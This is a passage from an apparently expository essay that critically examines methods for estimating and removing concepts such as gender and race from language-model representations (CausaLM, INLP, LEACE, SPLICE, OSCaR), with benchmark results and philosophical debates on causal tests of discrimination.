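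So there was no particular reason to expect that removing gender would damage information about race in these sentences, and the experiment could not show that the control task prevents such damage. The experimenters could fairly easily have tested this with the same templates by giving most of the women names typical of one race and most of the men names typical of the other. They could then have checked whether the estimate for gender stayed close to the truth as the correlation grew.

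### Why INLP's estimates were so high

Feder and colleagues suggest that INLP overestimates the effects because it does not preserve the control concepts, but this is hard to believe given their results. In the balanced setting, INLP's estimate for gender is 0.227 too high. Swapping race changes the classifier's output by only 0.014 in that setting, so losing information about race could hardly account for the error.

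INLP may have removed information about mood, which the classifier needs. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found in another experiment that it tends to delete far more than its target requires. But the comparison also used a different classifier for INLP. The original classifier reads BERT's representations of all the words in the sentence together with a summary vector. INLP works on a single vector, so it was applied only to the summary vector, and a logistic regression then predicted the mood from the result. The two classifiers would have disagreed to some extent even if INLP had removed nothing.

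The gender estimates fit this explanation quite well. They exceed the true effect by 0.227, 0.218 and 0.227 in the three settings, as if a roughly constant amount had been added each time. The pattern doesn't hold for race in the aggressive setting, where the excess drops from about 0.59 to 0.305, although absolute differences need not add up.

In *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024) enlarged the same collection to 40,000 sentences, added a third racial group, and trained logistic regressions on BERT's summary vector. With balanced training data, swapping race changed their classifier's output by 0.161. They halve the sum of absolute differences, so this corresponds to 0.322 on CausaLM's scale, compared with 0.014 for the classifier that reads every word. The datasets and versions of BERT are not identical, but the difference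 suggests that the kind of classifier given to INLP can respond very differently from the one INLP was supposed to explain.

An experimenter could determine how much of INLP's error came from this by training the same logistic regression on the unedited summary vector and measuring how far its predictions differ from those of the original classifier. The published results do not include this control.

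### How much retraining contributes

CausaLM's own estimate also compares two separately trained classifiers, on two encoders with different amounts of training. Suppose that forgetting gender had no effect, but retraining raised the probability of "joy" by two percentage points for half the sentences and lowered it by two for the other half, with opposite changes for "sadness". The average prediction would not change, but TReATE would be 0.04, close to the 0.046 that CausaLM reports for race in the balanced setting.

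Feder and colleagues describe the right control for this: computing the same estimate with a BERT that continued training without the forgetting task. They use that model when they compare accuracies, but their tables of effects leave it out. The confidence intervals reflect only how much the difference varies among test sentences, not how much it would vary if the classifiers were retrained. All the experiments used a single random seed.

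CausaLM's experiments on topics give some idea of how large the contribution might be. CausaLM used a statistical model to sort the vocabulary of the reviews into 50 topics, then trained encoders to forget the topic most typical of film reviews. Nobody can delete a topic from a review without rewriting it, so there is no known true effect to compare the estimate with. CausaLM instead checked whether the estimated effect was largest where the topic was most common.

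It was, but not by much in the balanced setting:

| Type of review | Average share of the film topic | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Films | 0.281 | 0.207 |
| DVDs | 0.225 | 0.185 |
| Books | 0.014 | 0.185 |
| Kitchen appliances | 0.002 | 0.147 |
| Electronics | 0.003 | 0.140 |

Reviews of kitchen appliances almost never mention anything related to films, yet forgetting the film topic changed the classifier's predictions for them about 70% as much as for film reviews. A classifier might use the absence of the topic as information, which would make some of this change a real effect. But in the balanced setting the topic barely correlates with whether a review is positive (correlation 0.002), so it is not obvious why the classifier would use it. I suspect much of the 0.14 change comes from retraining. The aggressive setting gives a clearer contrast, with 0.605 for films and 0.267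 for kitchen appliances.

### Scoring a deletion against a swap

The true effect of gender is measured by comparing a sentence about a woman with the same sentence about a man, but CausaLM compares a sentence with a version that has no gender. Feder and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and plan to address it, but say that the estimates are successful.

The success is odd because cleanly deleting gender should change the output less, on average, than swapping it. If removal moves each output to a point between the outputs for a woman and a man, and both genders are equally common, the average change is half the effect of the swap, as with the two scorers. If the new output lies outside that range, the average change is more than half.

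By this standard, the correct answers for gender would be about 0.043, 0.057 and 0.105, so CausaLM's estimates of 0.125, 0.135 and 0.241 are two to three times too high. For race in the aggressive setting, the correct answer would be about 0.17, but the estimate is 0.332. Half the swap effect is only a benchmark, because a retrained classifier doesn't have to give outputs in between. Still, we wouldn't expect a method that removed gender and changed nothing else to match the full swap effect so closely. The match may be partly a coincidence, in which the difference between deletion and swap makes the estimate too small and retraining makes it too large.

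The adjective experiments avoid this problem, since the counterfactual review has no adjectives either. All three estimates are slightly too low, by 0.012 to 0.031. But deleting "lovely" from a review removes a word of praise, whereas the forgetting task only penalises an encoder for revealing that a *hidden* word was an adjective. An encoder could do this task well and still represent every visible "lovely". There is no clear reason why the two operations should have the same effect on a sentiment classifier, so their agreement is hard to interpret.

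### What the control task adds

An experimenter could measure the control task's contribution by estimating the same effect with and without it and comparing both estimates with the true effect. Feder and colleagues do not report this comparison. They only plot the training losses with and without the control task, for adjectives and topics. For adjectives, the loss on the target task rose higher and settled later with the control task, and the encoder guessed hidden words about equally well either way.

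The plotted losses for gender come from a run without a control task, and the paper's overview lists the control tasks as optional, so it is not entirely clear whether the estimates for gender and race used one.

In the experiment that comes closest to a test, the encoder forgot the film topic while preserving a second topic. The estimated effect on film reviews fell from 0.207 to 0.190 in the balanced setting and from 0.260 to 0.247 in the gentle one, but rose slightly from 0.605 to 0.607 in the aggressive one. Feder and colleagues interpret the decreases as a sign that confounding accounted for some of the original estimate.

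That could be right, but the changes are small and one goes the other way. Each estimate comes from a single training run, so the changes could also be noise. The comparison is between one control and two, so it doesn't measure what the first control contributed. The argument for the control task rests much more on theory, which is reasonably strong for the hiring example, than on the experiments.

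### CEBaB: a test on edited restaurant reviews

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct evaluation outside the original paper, though two of CausaLM's creators worked on it. The team started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to rewrite them so that only one aspect changed. The aspects are food, service, ambiance and noise, and each is positive, negative or unmentioned. An editor might turn "excellent lobster" into "terrible lobster" and leave the rude waiter alone. This produced 15,089 texts in total. When other workers labelled the edited aspects, the majority label matched the editor's goal in 99% of cases.

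The models under study predict a review's overall rating. Abraham and colleagues ran each model on pairs of reviews that differed in one aspect, then tested how well several methods could estimate the change in the model's output without seeing the edited review. The edits hold the other three aspects fixed, so the true change is again a direct effect. This test is harder than CausaLM's original one because it scores the estimate for each review, including the direction of the change.

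These are the errors for a BERT model that predicts one to five stars. Lower is better.

| Method | Overall error | Error in direction | Error in size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Similar review | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

"Similar review" is a simple baseline that finds another real review with the desired combination of aspects and compares the model's outputs for the two reviews. S-Learner fits a logistic regression that predicts the model's output from the four aspects, then changes one aspect. Both methods need a label for every aspect, which separate classifiers provide.

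CausaLM estimated the size of the effects no better than random guessing. INLP had a lower overall error, even though only CausaLM protected an aspect, the one most correlated with the target. This reverses the ranking in the original paper. Abraham and colleagues suggest that accuracy may depend on a close connection to the original model, since INLP edits the model's existing representation while CausaLM trains a new model. If they are right, retraining hurt CausaLM's estimates more than the control task helped them.

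INLP also had the lower overall error for RoBERTa and GPT-2, and for versions of the task with two or three ratings instead of five. CausaLM did better only for an LSTM, an older type of network. But its error in direction for the LSTM was 1.00, the same as for random guesses, and its overall error was practically equal to its error in size. A method that predicted almost no effect every time would produce this pattern, so I wouldn't count the LSTM result as a success.

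The test puts CausaLM at a disadvantage because CausaLM can only estimate what happens when an aspect disappears from a review, while about two fifths of the edited pairs swap a positive opinion for a negative one or the reverse. But INLP has the same limitation. Abraham and colleagues also gave forgetting a weight of 0.1 instead of 1 and trained the encoder for three passes through the data instead of five. A low weight should help preserve the control concept but may leave more of the target behind. They don't report how well their encoders forgot the target, so a failed removal could explain part of the result.

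### Later benchmarks and the choice of reference

Later work on CEBaB mostly moved away from deleting concepts. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) trains a second model to imitate the original on real reviews and to predict what the original would output if a given aspect changed. Training requires pairs of reviews that differ in one aspect, either edited by people or matched from existing reviews. Both versions did better on CEBaB than earlier methods. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) either has a language model write the edited review or searches for a suitable match, and searching can be up to 1,000 times faster.

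In January 2026, Toker, Calderon and colleagues published *LIBERTy*, a benchmark with longer texts and more complicated causal graphs. They tested eight methods, not including CausaLM. Of these, only LEACE erases a concept, and they applied it to posts describing symptoms, where a symptom can meaningfully be absent. Its average error was 0.65, against 0.36 for the best method, which matches texts using a model trained on the same task. LEACE correctly ranked two changes by their effect 46% of the time, about what guessing would give, and the best method did so 75% of the time.

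These results don't show how well CausaLM works, because LEACE protects no control concept. They also depend on a different definition of the true effect. Toker and colleagues specify a causal graph for each dataset and have GPT-4o write a text from the resulting values. When they change one concept, they let everything it causes change too, then have GPT-4o write the text again with the same template and invented author.

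In the dataset of job applications, gender affects an applicant's quality only through things like education and work experience. The true effect of gender is therefore a total effect, which includes the part that passes through work experience. If CausaLM worked perfectly with work experience as a control, it would leave that part out and score poorly as a result.

Changing the reference reversed one ranking. Counterfactuals written by language models did better than matching on CEBaB, where people had edited the reviews, but worse on the new benchmark. Toker and colleagues think this is because language models are good at imitating how a person would edit a text, but not necessarily at working out what else would have been different if the concept had changed.

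## Which correlated concepts should be held fixed

An auditor who wants to measure the direct effect of gender has to hold work experience fixed as a control concept, while one who wants the total effect has to let it change. Other concepts need different treatment, depending on how they came to be correlated with gender.

### Four roles a correlated concept can play

Suppose again that the biographies come from two websites, one with 80% women and the other with 20%. The first site edits its biographies into a polished style, and the hospital's model gives one point for polish. Women then average 0.8 points and men 0.2, but none of this gap comes from gender. The website is a *confounder*, so the auditor should hold it fixed whether she wants the total or the direct effect. Holding style fixed would also work, since the website affects the score only through style.

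Feder and colleagues describe a medical case with higher stakes. A doctor who happens to treat many severely depressed patients also writes wordy notes. A classifier trained on these notes may learn to treat wordiness as a sign of depression. It would then do well on this doctor's patients but could fail on other doctors' patients.

If gender affects who goes into nursing, profession is a *mediator*. It is held fixed when measuring the direct effect and allowed to change with gender when measuring the total effect. An auditor with several mediators can also treat them differently. She might hold nursing experience fixed but let career breaks change with gender, because she thinks a hospital may reward experience but should not penalise parents. This gives a *path-specific effect*, which counts only some of the paths from gender to the score. According to Phenomenal World (2019), users of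 this method decide which paths are fair and keep only the effects along them.

Holding fixed a *common consequence* of two concepts can mislead an auditor. Suppose gender and profession are unrelated, half of the applicants are women, half are nurses, and a mentoring network admits every woman and every nurse. All the men in the network are then nurses, but only half of the women are. Scorer 1, which outputs profession alone, gives male members an average of 1 and female members an average of 0. An auditor who compares only members sees a gap that doesn't exist among applicants as a whole. Fitting LEACE on members only will also remove part of profession, because gender and profession have a covariance of −0.44 inside the network.

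*Selecting* people by membership in the network creates the false association. Editing every biography to mention the network would not create one, because it would leave each applicant's gender and profession unchanged. Kruskal's objection to the Berkeley analysis, that the women who applied to engineering might be stronger applicants than the men, concerned this kind of selection.

A *proxy* is a concept through which the model infers the target. Suppose the hospital has deleted all names and pronouns, and its model subtracts 1.2 points for the phrase "captain of the women's chess club" because the phrase indicated a woman in the training data. An experimenter who holds club membership fixed as a control concept will see no change in the score and conclude that the model does not rely on gender. To detect this kind of reliance, she has to remove the proxy along with gender.

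In the causal graph, however, a proxy looks just like a mediator. Gender influences who joins the club, and the club influences the score. The model's formula is also the same whether it learned the penalty because the club indicated gender or because chess captains made poor nurses. Researchers could distinguish these two explanations only from the training history, and even that would not settle what the hospital may fairly take into account. Weinberger (2023) makes a similar point in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* about job qualifications, which also carry information about race. Researchers who hold qualifications fixed when testing for discrimination are making the moral assumption that an employer may consider them.

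### Why the data do not settle the role

The hiring figures could arise in at least three ways. Gender could influence profession, or the two could share a common cause. Gender and profession could also be unrelated in the population, if the people who compiled the biographies were four times as likely to include someone who fitted the stereotype. The compilers would then include 80 of every 100 female nurses but only 20 of every 100 women in other jobs.

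The total effect of gender on scorer 1 is 1.2 in the first history and 0 in the other two. The auditor therefore needs to know how people choose careers, or how the data was compiled, to decide whether profession should change with gender. The order of events helps a little, since a person's career does not usually determine their gender. With other concepts, even the direction is unclear. In Feder and colleagues' example of political journalism, the politician being discussed and the writer's adjectives are correlated, but the graph doesn't show whether one affects the other or something else affects both.

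The direct effect is less sensitive to this uncertainty, because in all three histories the auditor should hold profession fixed and she gets the same answer. She can still go wrong if she holds it fixed by comparing people within a profession. If writing skill also influences who becomes a nurse, male and female nurses may write differently, and a real model could respond to that difference.

Feder and colleagues accept that different control concepts will probably give different estimates. They argue that methods without a causal graph also rely on assumptions, but unstated ones. They can check whether the trained encoder preserved profession, but these checks can't establish that profession was the right concept to hold fixed.

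### When the target determines the control concept

An example in an appendix to the CausaLM paper shows what happens when the target concept influences the concept an experimenter wants to preserve. A classifier reads a doctor's note and decides whether the hospital should keep or release the patient. Anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts influence the doctor's recommendation, which shapes the note.

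Suppose the auditor wants to know how depression affects the classifier's decision. Feder and colleagues concede that their estimate would mix depression's direct effect with its indirect effect through the recommendation. Naming the recommendation as a control concept would not separate the two effects, because an encoder cannot preserve everything about the recommendation while removing everything about depression.

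A simplified version shows why. Suppose half of the patients have depression, half independently have anxiety, and the doctor recommends a hospital stay for anyone who has either. Two thirds of the patients with this recommendation have depression, and none of the others do, so knowing only the recommendation is enough to guess depression correctly 75% of the time. An encoder that lowers this accuracy to 50% must have removed some information about the recommendation.

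Feder and colleagues also consider a graph in which depression alone determines the recommendation. Forgetting depression then also means forgetting the recommendation, and nobody can know what the doctor would have recommended without the depression. They conclude that an experimenter could not estimate either concept's effect on the classifier.

This claim is right about removal but seems too strong for effects in general. If nothing else links depression to the note, the auditor can compare the classifier's decisions on notes about depressed patients with its decisions on other notes. The difference is the total effect of having depression. She cannot divide that effect into direct and indirect parts if the doctor always follows the rule, because then no patient has depression or the recommendation without the other.

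The graphs themselves also present a difficulty. Feder and colleagues say that a note without a recommendation would be blank under their graph, so depression can affect the note only through the recommendation, and its direct effect is zero by assumption. Their warning about mixed effects matters more in a realistic graph, where the doctor also describes the patient's mood. An auditor could then write a note that keeps the recommendation but describes a cheerful patient. The classifier would produce a decision, but if no doctor ever writes such notes, that decision may be poor evidence of how the classifier behaves in the hospital.

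### The objection that gender cannot vary alone

The discussion so far treats gender and profession as separate concepts. Some critics of causal tests for discrimination reject this separation. Issa Kohler-Hausmann developed this argument about race in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019). Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) applied it to sex and to algorithms in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*

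Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, set out the argument in order to answer it. Adapted from race to gender, it runs:

1. A model directly discriminates against a woman only if her gender causes her to get a worse score.
2. Gender can be a cause in a causal model only if someone could, at least in principle, change it separately from the other variables.
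3. Gender partly consists in social facts that correlate with it, so nobody could change it separately from them.
4. Therefore causal models cannot represent gender discrimination.

Premise 1 matches how courts and social scientists often test for discrimination, but Kohler-Hausmann rejects it as a definition. She argues that calling something discrimination both describes and condemns it, and that no measured effect can justify that judgment without an account of what the group is and how people ought to treat its members.

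Premise 2 requires *modularity*. Each arrow in a causal graph stands for a separate mechanism, and replacing one mechanism must leave the others unchanged. Pearl's direct effect for Berkeley, which changes only the sex on the application form, depends on modularity.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann defend premise 3 by comparing sex with religion. Being Catholic doesn't cause a person to believe that the Pope is infallible, or vice versa. The belief is part of what Catholicism is, as hydrogen is part of water. A graph with an arrow from "Catholic" to "Sunday Mass" would imply that all Catholics could attend a Saturday service at a synagogue instead, while Catholicism stayed the same. They think department choice is related to sex in a similar way. They write that "math is a male-y thing". On their view, if as many women as men applied to mathematics, being a woman would no longer mean what it means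 now.

They also ask why rejecting women is worse than rejecting people with attached earlobes. A professor who rejected people for their earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but most people wouldn't regard it as the same kind of wrong. It would become one if society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics. So what makes sex discrimination especially wrong depends on social patterns and not just on a bodily trait.

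The earlobe argument explains well why sex discrimination matters, but it gives weaker support to the claim that these patterns are part of any particular applicant's sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann allow that one person can depart from the pattern, as a Catholic who never goes to Mass does, and male nurses exist. The objection must therefore be that a male nurse differs from a female nurse in more than one detail, because people see him as a man in a woman's job.

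Kohler-Hausmann gives an example from hiring experiments. Because American states have neglected black schools, an employer may assume that a black applicant's high-school diploma represents a worse education than a white applicant's. So even if a researcher gives both applicants the same diploma, the employer may not see them as equally educated.

A statistician might call this an interaction, like the one in the scorer that rewards only female nurses. Mossé and colleagues answer that an interaction term presupposes two things that can vary separately, and the objection is that these cannot. But they can in a model whose representation stores G and P as separate numbers, because an experimenter can set either number and leave the other alone. The objection then applies only to how the operation is interpreted, since the number G may capture very little of what it means to be a woman.

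### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

Kohler-Hausmann discusses a reply by the statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin, who propose studying the decision-maker instead of the applicant. The experimenter changes only the race that an employer perceives, when the employer first learns of it. The applicant's earlier history, including education and work, can stay fixed. This approach seems to suit a language model well, because the model receives only text.

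It is not obvious what a perception of race includes. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) cites studies in which names typical of black Americans also triggered beliefs about social class and criminal record. A researcher has to decide whether those beliefs are part of perceiving race, because this can't be determined by her statistical method. If they are, holding them fixed removes part of the effect she wants to measure. If they are separate, she has to hold them fixed to avoid confounding.

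They illustrate the problem with an imaginary society that believes in witches. A woman moves her lips and waves a small stick. If she has warts and a pointed hat, onlookers see a witch casting a spell. Otherwise they see someone talking to herself and moving a branch. The hat changes how they understand the whole scene, including the stick.

An encoder might represent "Five years on a surgical ward" differently after "Sara" than after "Dan", even in the part of the representation that records professional experience. An auditor should count this difference as an effect of gender, because the two applicants have the same experience. She would miss it if she held fixed the model's representation of experience instead of the experience the biography describes.

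### Varying a signal

Weinberger argues that many experiments that test for an effect of race change only a *signal* of race, such as the name on a CV. Experimenters change the signal to what it would probably have been if the applicant had been of another race.

Weinberger borrows an example from Kohler-Hausmann, who imagines a society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. Kohler-Hausmann argues that being a Royal is a social status, and that nobody could understand it by studying the effects of capes. Weinberger agrees that being a Royal is a social status but thinks that capes still make a good test. Giving a commoner a cape and stick does not make her a Royal, but if people then step aside for her, the experiment has shown that they treat Royals differently.

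The best-known experiment of this kind is by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent employers CVs with randomly assigned names. CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with black-sounding names. The test depends on employers inferring race from the name, so Bertrand and Mullainathan left out names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately African-American but were not perceived that way by people in a survey.

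An auditor can do the same with "Sara" and "she". CausaLM's test sentences work like this, and the method suits them because they contain few other signals of gender. Full biographies are harder because much of their other wording reveals gender, so an auditor who swaps only names and pronouns will leave conflicting signals in the text.

Changing more signals also makes it hard to decide where to stop. After the first presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a play in which a man copied Hillary Clinton's words and gestures and a woman copied Donald Trump's. Many in the audience liked the male "Clinton" less than the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. Perhaps the actor should have smiled less, since people react differently to a smiling man. But then it is hard to say which other gestures should have stayed the same. Weinberger accepts that when the list of signals has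 no clear end, a claim about the effect of gender no longer has a clear causal meaning.

Mossé and colleagues also object that Weinberger's reply works only if he counts education, income and even subordination as signals of race instead of parts of it. Race would then be little more than appearance and ancestry, which is the view the critics reject. This objection matters less to an auditor who claims only that a model responds to names and pronouns, but it matters again once she calls that response gender discrimination.

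### Treating gender as a summary of more detailed facts

Mossé and colleagues accept that race and gender may partly consist of social facts, but argue that they can still be causes. Suppose a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing its exact shade, say from crimson to cyan. It would still be odd to deny that redness causes the pecking. "Red" and "crimson" belong in two causal models of the same situation, one coarse and one detailed, and modularity has to hold only within each model.

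Gender can likewise be a variable in a coarse model that summarises names, appearance, social position and other facts in a detailed one. Changing gender then means changing some of those facts. For the summary to be accurate, different ways of making the change should have roughly the same effect, just as changing crimson to cyan has the same effect on the bird as changing scarlet to turquoise. Mossé and colleagues call this *causal consistency*, and it can fail. In the case of race, replacing "Harvard" on a CV with "Howard", a historically black university, may affect callbacks differently from replacing "Greg" with "Jamal".

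An auditor can test this on a model fairly easily by signaling gender through the name alone, through pronouns alone, or through words such as "husband", and comparing the changes in score. If the changes are similar, a single figure reasonably summarizes the effect of gender. If they differ widely, she should report each change separately.

Even a consistent summary does not determine what to hold fixed. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court considered an employer who fired a gay man. A woman attracted to men would have kept the job, so the majority found sex discrimination. The dissenting justices replied that the employer would also have fired a woman attracted to women. Both sides imagined changing the employee's sex, but the majority held the sex of the employee's partners fixed, while the dissenters held sexual orientation fixed. More evidence about the employer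 would not have settled which comparison was right.

### What to state before a removal

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not think that empirical tests of discrimination are impossible. They ask researchers to say what they take race to be and what they consider fair treatment. Mossé and colleagues also want such assumptions in the open, where others can challenge them. Before removing gender from the hospital's model, an auditor should therefore write down:

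- what she counts as gender, for example names, pronouns and words such as "husband", but not job titles;
- what role she gives each correlated concept, and what evidence outside the model supports it;
- whether she wants the direct effect, the total effect or the effect along certain paths, and which concepts she will therefore hold fixed;
- which of these choices are moral ones, such as the view that a hospital may reward experience;
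- whether she is comparing women with men or texts that reveal gender with texts that do not, and for which applicants;
- how well a probe should still predict gender afterwards, which in the hiring example is 80% if profession stays intact.

If she is unsure about a role, she can report the result under each possibility.

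## Projections that protect a second concept

An auditor who has decided to hold profession fixed still needs an eraser that can do it. CausaLM trains a new encoder for this purpose, so its estimate compares two separately trained classifiers. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters propose a projection called SPLICE that works on the original model's representation instead. Like LEACE, it achieves linear guardedness for gender. It also takes labels for a control concept, such as profession, and leaves their covariance with the representation unchanged. (Some later papers call the method SPLINCE.)

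### Two constraints on one projection

Write x for the representation, shifted so that its average is zero, z for the target concept and y for the control concept. SPLICE multiplies x by a matrix A that meets two constraints:

- A Cov(x, z) = 0, the kernel constraint;
- A Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y), the range constraint.

The *kernel* of a matrix is the set of vectors it maps to zero, and its *range* is the set of vectors it can produce. A projection leaves every vector in its range unchanged, so the second constraint requires the covariance with profession to be in the range. The first constraint is linear guardedness. LEACE also meets it, then chooses the range that moves the representations least. SPLICE uses part of the freedom in choosing the range to protect the control concept, and the rest to keep the movement small.

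The solution is

A = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW.

The formula first applies W, which whitens the data as in LEACE. The columns of U span the whitened directions that are uncorrelated with the target. The columns of V span the whitened covariance with the control concept, plus every direction perpendicular to both concepts' covariances. The middle part of the formula moves each point along the target's direction until it lands in the space spanned by V, and W⁺ then undoes the whitening. Setting V equal to U gives LEACE.

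No solution exists if the two covariances point in the same direction, because A would have to both delete and preserve the same vector. SPLICE and LEACE are identical if the covariances are perpendicular after whitening. This happens when the best linear estimates of gender and profession from the representation are uncorrelated, in which case profession needs no protection.

### Scorer 1 with profession protected

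In the hiring example, the covariance with gender is (1, 0.6) and the covariance with profession is (0.6, 1). The representation has only two dimensions, so the constraints determine A completely. It turns (G, P) into approximately

(0.94P − 0.56G, 1.56P − 0.94G).

Scorer 1 reads the second number, which used to be P.

| Applicant | Share of applicants | Score before | After LEACE | After SPLICE |
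| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Female nurse | 40% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| Male nurse | 10% | 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Woman, not a nurse | 10% | −1 | −1.6 | −2.5 |
| Man, not a nurse | 40% | −1 | −0.4 | −0.63 |

After SPLICE, nurses still score 2 points more than other applicants on average, so SPLICE has protected the covariance with profession. After LEACE, the difference is only 1.28 points. SPLICE's score is LEACE's score divided by 0.64, so SPLICE makes up for the lost covariance by enlarging everything LEACE leaves, including the penalty for women, which grows from 1.2 points to almost 1.9.

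The enlargement gets worse as the correlation rises. If gender and profession agreed for 90% of applicants instead of 80%, a male nurse would score 5 and a female nurse 0.56.

SPLICE may still be an improvement for the hospital. If the hospital interviews everyone who scores above 0.5, every nurse gets an interview again, whereas after LEACE only the male nurses do. But SPLICE doesn't help the auditor. It changes the score by 0.375 for the 80% of applicants whose gender and profession agree and by 1.5 for the rest. The average change is 0.6, the same as with LEACE and the smallest that any such removal allows. SPLICE also leaves scorer 2 unchanged, as LEACE does, so the auditor would still reach the wrong verdict on both scorers.

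Preserving the covariance with profession does not yield a direct effect, because many different scores have that same covariance. P itself satisfies the range constraint and is the score that a correct removal would leave, but its covariance of 0.6 with gender violates the kernel constraint. Protecting a different quantity doesn't help either. If the auditor protected only the part of profession that gender cannot predict, P − 0.6G, SPLICE would become LEACE.

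*Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that neither method's constraints condition on the task label. It instead imposes a constraint separately within each value of that label, which in the hiring example means separately for nurses and other applicants. Profession is constant within each group, so the covariance with gender points along (1, 0). The eraser then deletes only the gender coordinate, which gives the right answers for both scorers but leaves gender predictable from profession.

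### When the protection makes no difference

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters prove that if two projections have the same kernel, unregularised linear heads refitted after each one make identical predictions. The predictions match because an invertible linear map turns the output of one projection into the output of the other, and a linear head can absorb this map into its weights. The proof assumes that the loss has a unique minimum.

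In the hiring example, a head refitted after SPLICE would simply use a smaller weight than one refitted after LEACE.

Protection can therefore help when the head is frozen and cannot adjust its weights, or when it is refitted with regularisation. Regularisation penalises large weights, so the head relies more on signals that are already large, and SPLICE enlarges the signal for the control concept. In an experiment on biographies, the difference between SPLICE and the other projections disappeared when the regularisation was weak enough.

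### Biographies with an adjustable correlation

For that experiment, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters used *Bias in Bios* to classify whether a biography's subject is a professor, and removed gender as a concept. They built training sets of 75,000 biographies, half of them of professors. Across these sets, the share of men who were professors and the share of women who were not ranged from 50% to 90%. They fine-tuned BERT on each set, applied the projections to its last layer and refitted a regularised logistic regression. Gender and profession were uncorrelated in the 25,000 test biographies, so a classifier that favoured either gender would do badly on at least one group.

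SPLICE's advantage over the other methods, which included LEACE and the older projection method SAL, grew with the correlation. This held for both overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and label. The same pattern appeared in a smaller experiment on detecting toxic comments, where the target concept was the language of the comment.

At 90% agreement, LEACE preserved only 7% of the covariance with the professor label (measured by squared length), and SAL preserved 0.1%. In the hiring example, LEACE preserves a similar share, about 8%, if gender and profession agree for 90% of applicants.

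These correlations were artificial, though. On the full dataset, with all 28 professions and a frozen last layer, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Gap between men and women (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No removal | 81.31 | 14.20 |
| SAL | 78.35 | 13.26 |
| LEACE | 81.07 | 12.12 |
| SPLICE | 81.11 | 12.36 |

The gap is the difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their true professions. SPLICE's accuracy is 0.04 points higher than LEACE's, and each accuracy has a standard error of 0.13. Naming the professions as control concepts therefore had no measurable benefit here, even with a frozen head.

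### Stereotypes and facts in language models

SPLICE is a more natural fit for language models, because refitting their last layer usually takes too much compute. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters applied it to three Llama models, aiming to remove gender stereotypes about professions while keeping factual gender information. They gave the models prompts such as "The plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession had a stereotype score, which is high for "plumber" and low for "nurse". It also had a factual score for gender that is part of the word's meaning, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress".

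They fitted the projections on 219 professions and tested them on 101 others, choosing the test prompts so that the two scores were uncorrelated. A regression estimated how much each score affects the odds of "he" over "she". In the table, a value of 4 means raising a score by one unit multiplies the odds by four, and 1 means no effect.

| Model | Method | Stereotype | Fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
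| Llama 2 7B | No removal | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| | SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | No removal | 3.84 | 20.20 |
| | LEACE | 0.88 | 16.32 |
| | SPLICE | 0.81 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | No removal | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| | SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

For Llama 3 8B, SPLICE preserved more of the factual effect than LEACE did. For the two Llama 2 models, SPLICE increased the effect by more than 50%. A developer who wants the model to rely on facts may welcome this increase, but it is hard to call it preservation. On the regression's logarithmic scale, LEACE lowered the factual coefficient of Llama 2 7B by 0.26 and SPLICE raised it by 0.43, so LEACE stayed closer to the original. LEACE also stayed closer for Llama 2 13B. The reported significance test only checked whether SPLICE's factual coefficient was higher than LEACE's, so a coefficient that overshoots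 the original passes easily.

The results resemble those for scorer 1. SPLICE gave the control concept more weight but also pushed the effect of the stereotype further past zero. After removal, all the stereotype values are below 1, with SPLICE's the lowest, so the models became slightly less likely to write "he" after a stereotypically male profession. A likely cause is that the two scores correlate among the training professions. Removing the stereotype then removes some covariance with the factual score, and SPLICE enlarges the remaining covariance to compensate.

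Applying SPLICE to several layers of Llama 2 7B could produce even larger distortions. The factual value was originally 15.71. It became 37.94 when SPLICE edited the last three layers, 15.09 for the last five and 78.17 for the last nine. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters acknowledge that prioritizing the covariance over keeping edits small can distort the representation, and that no theory yet predicts when SPLICE will outperform LEACE.

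The distortion is visible in their experiment on photographs, which removed smiling from images of faces and protected glasses. In the sample, 90% of the smiling people wore glasses and 10% of the others did. SPLICE darkened the glasses of people who weren't smiling and lightened the area around the eyes of smiling people without glasses. Both groups break the correlation, like the male nurses and the women in other jobs, whose scores also changed most.

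### OSCaR: separating two concepts without deleting either

If removing gender completely would also remove some information about profession, an experimenter can keep more of that information by removing less of gender. *OSCaR* (Dev, Li and colleagues, 2020) keeps gender in the word vectors but separates it from occupation. It uses word lists to find one direction for gender and one for occupations, then rotates word vectors so that the two directions become perpendicular. The rotation changes only the part of each vector that lies in the plane containing both directions. One direction stays fixed, the other turns until it is perpendicular to the first, and vectors in between turn part of the way.

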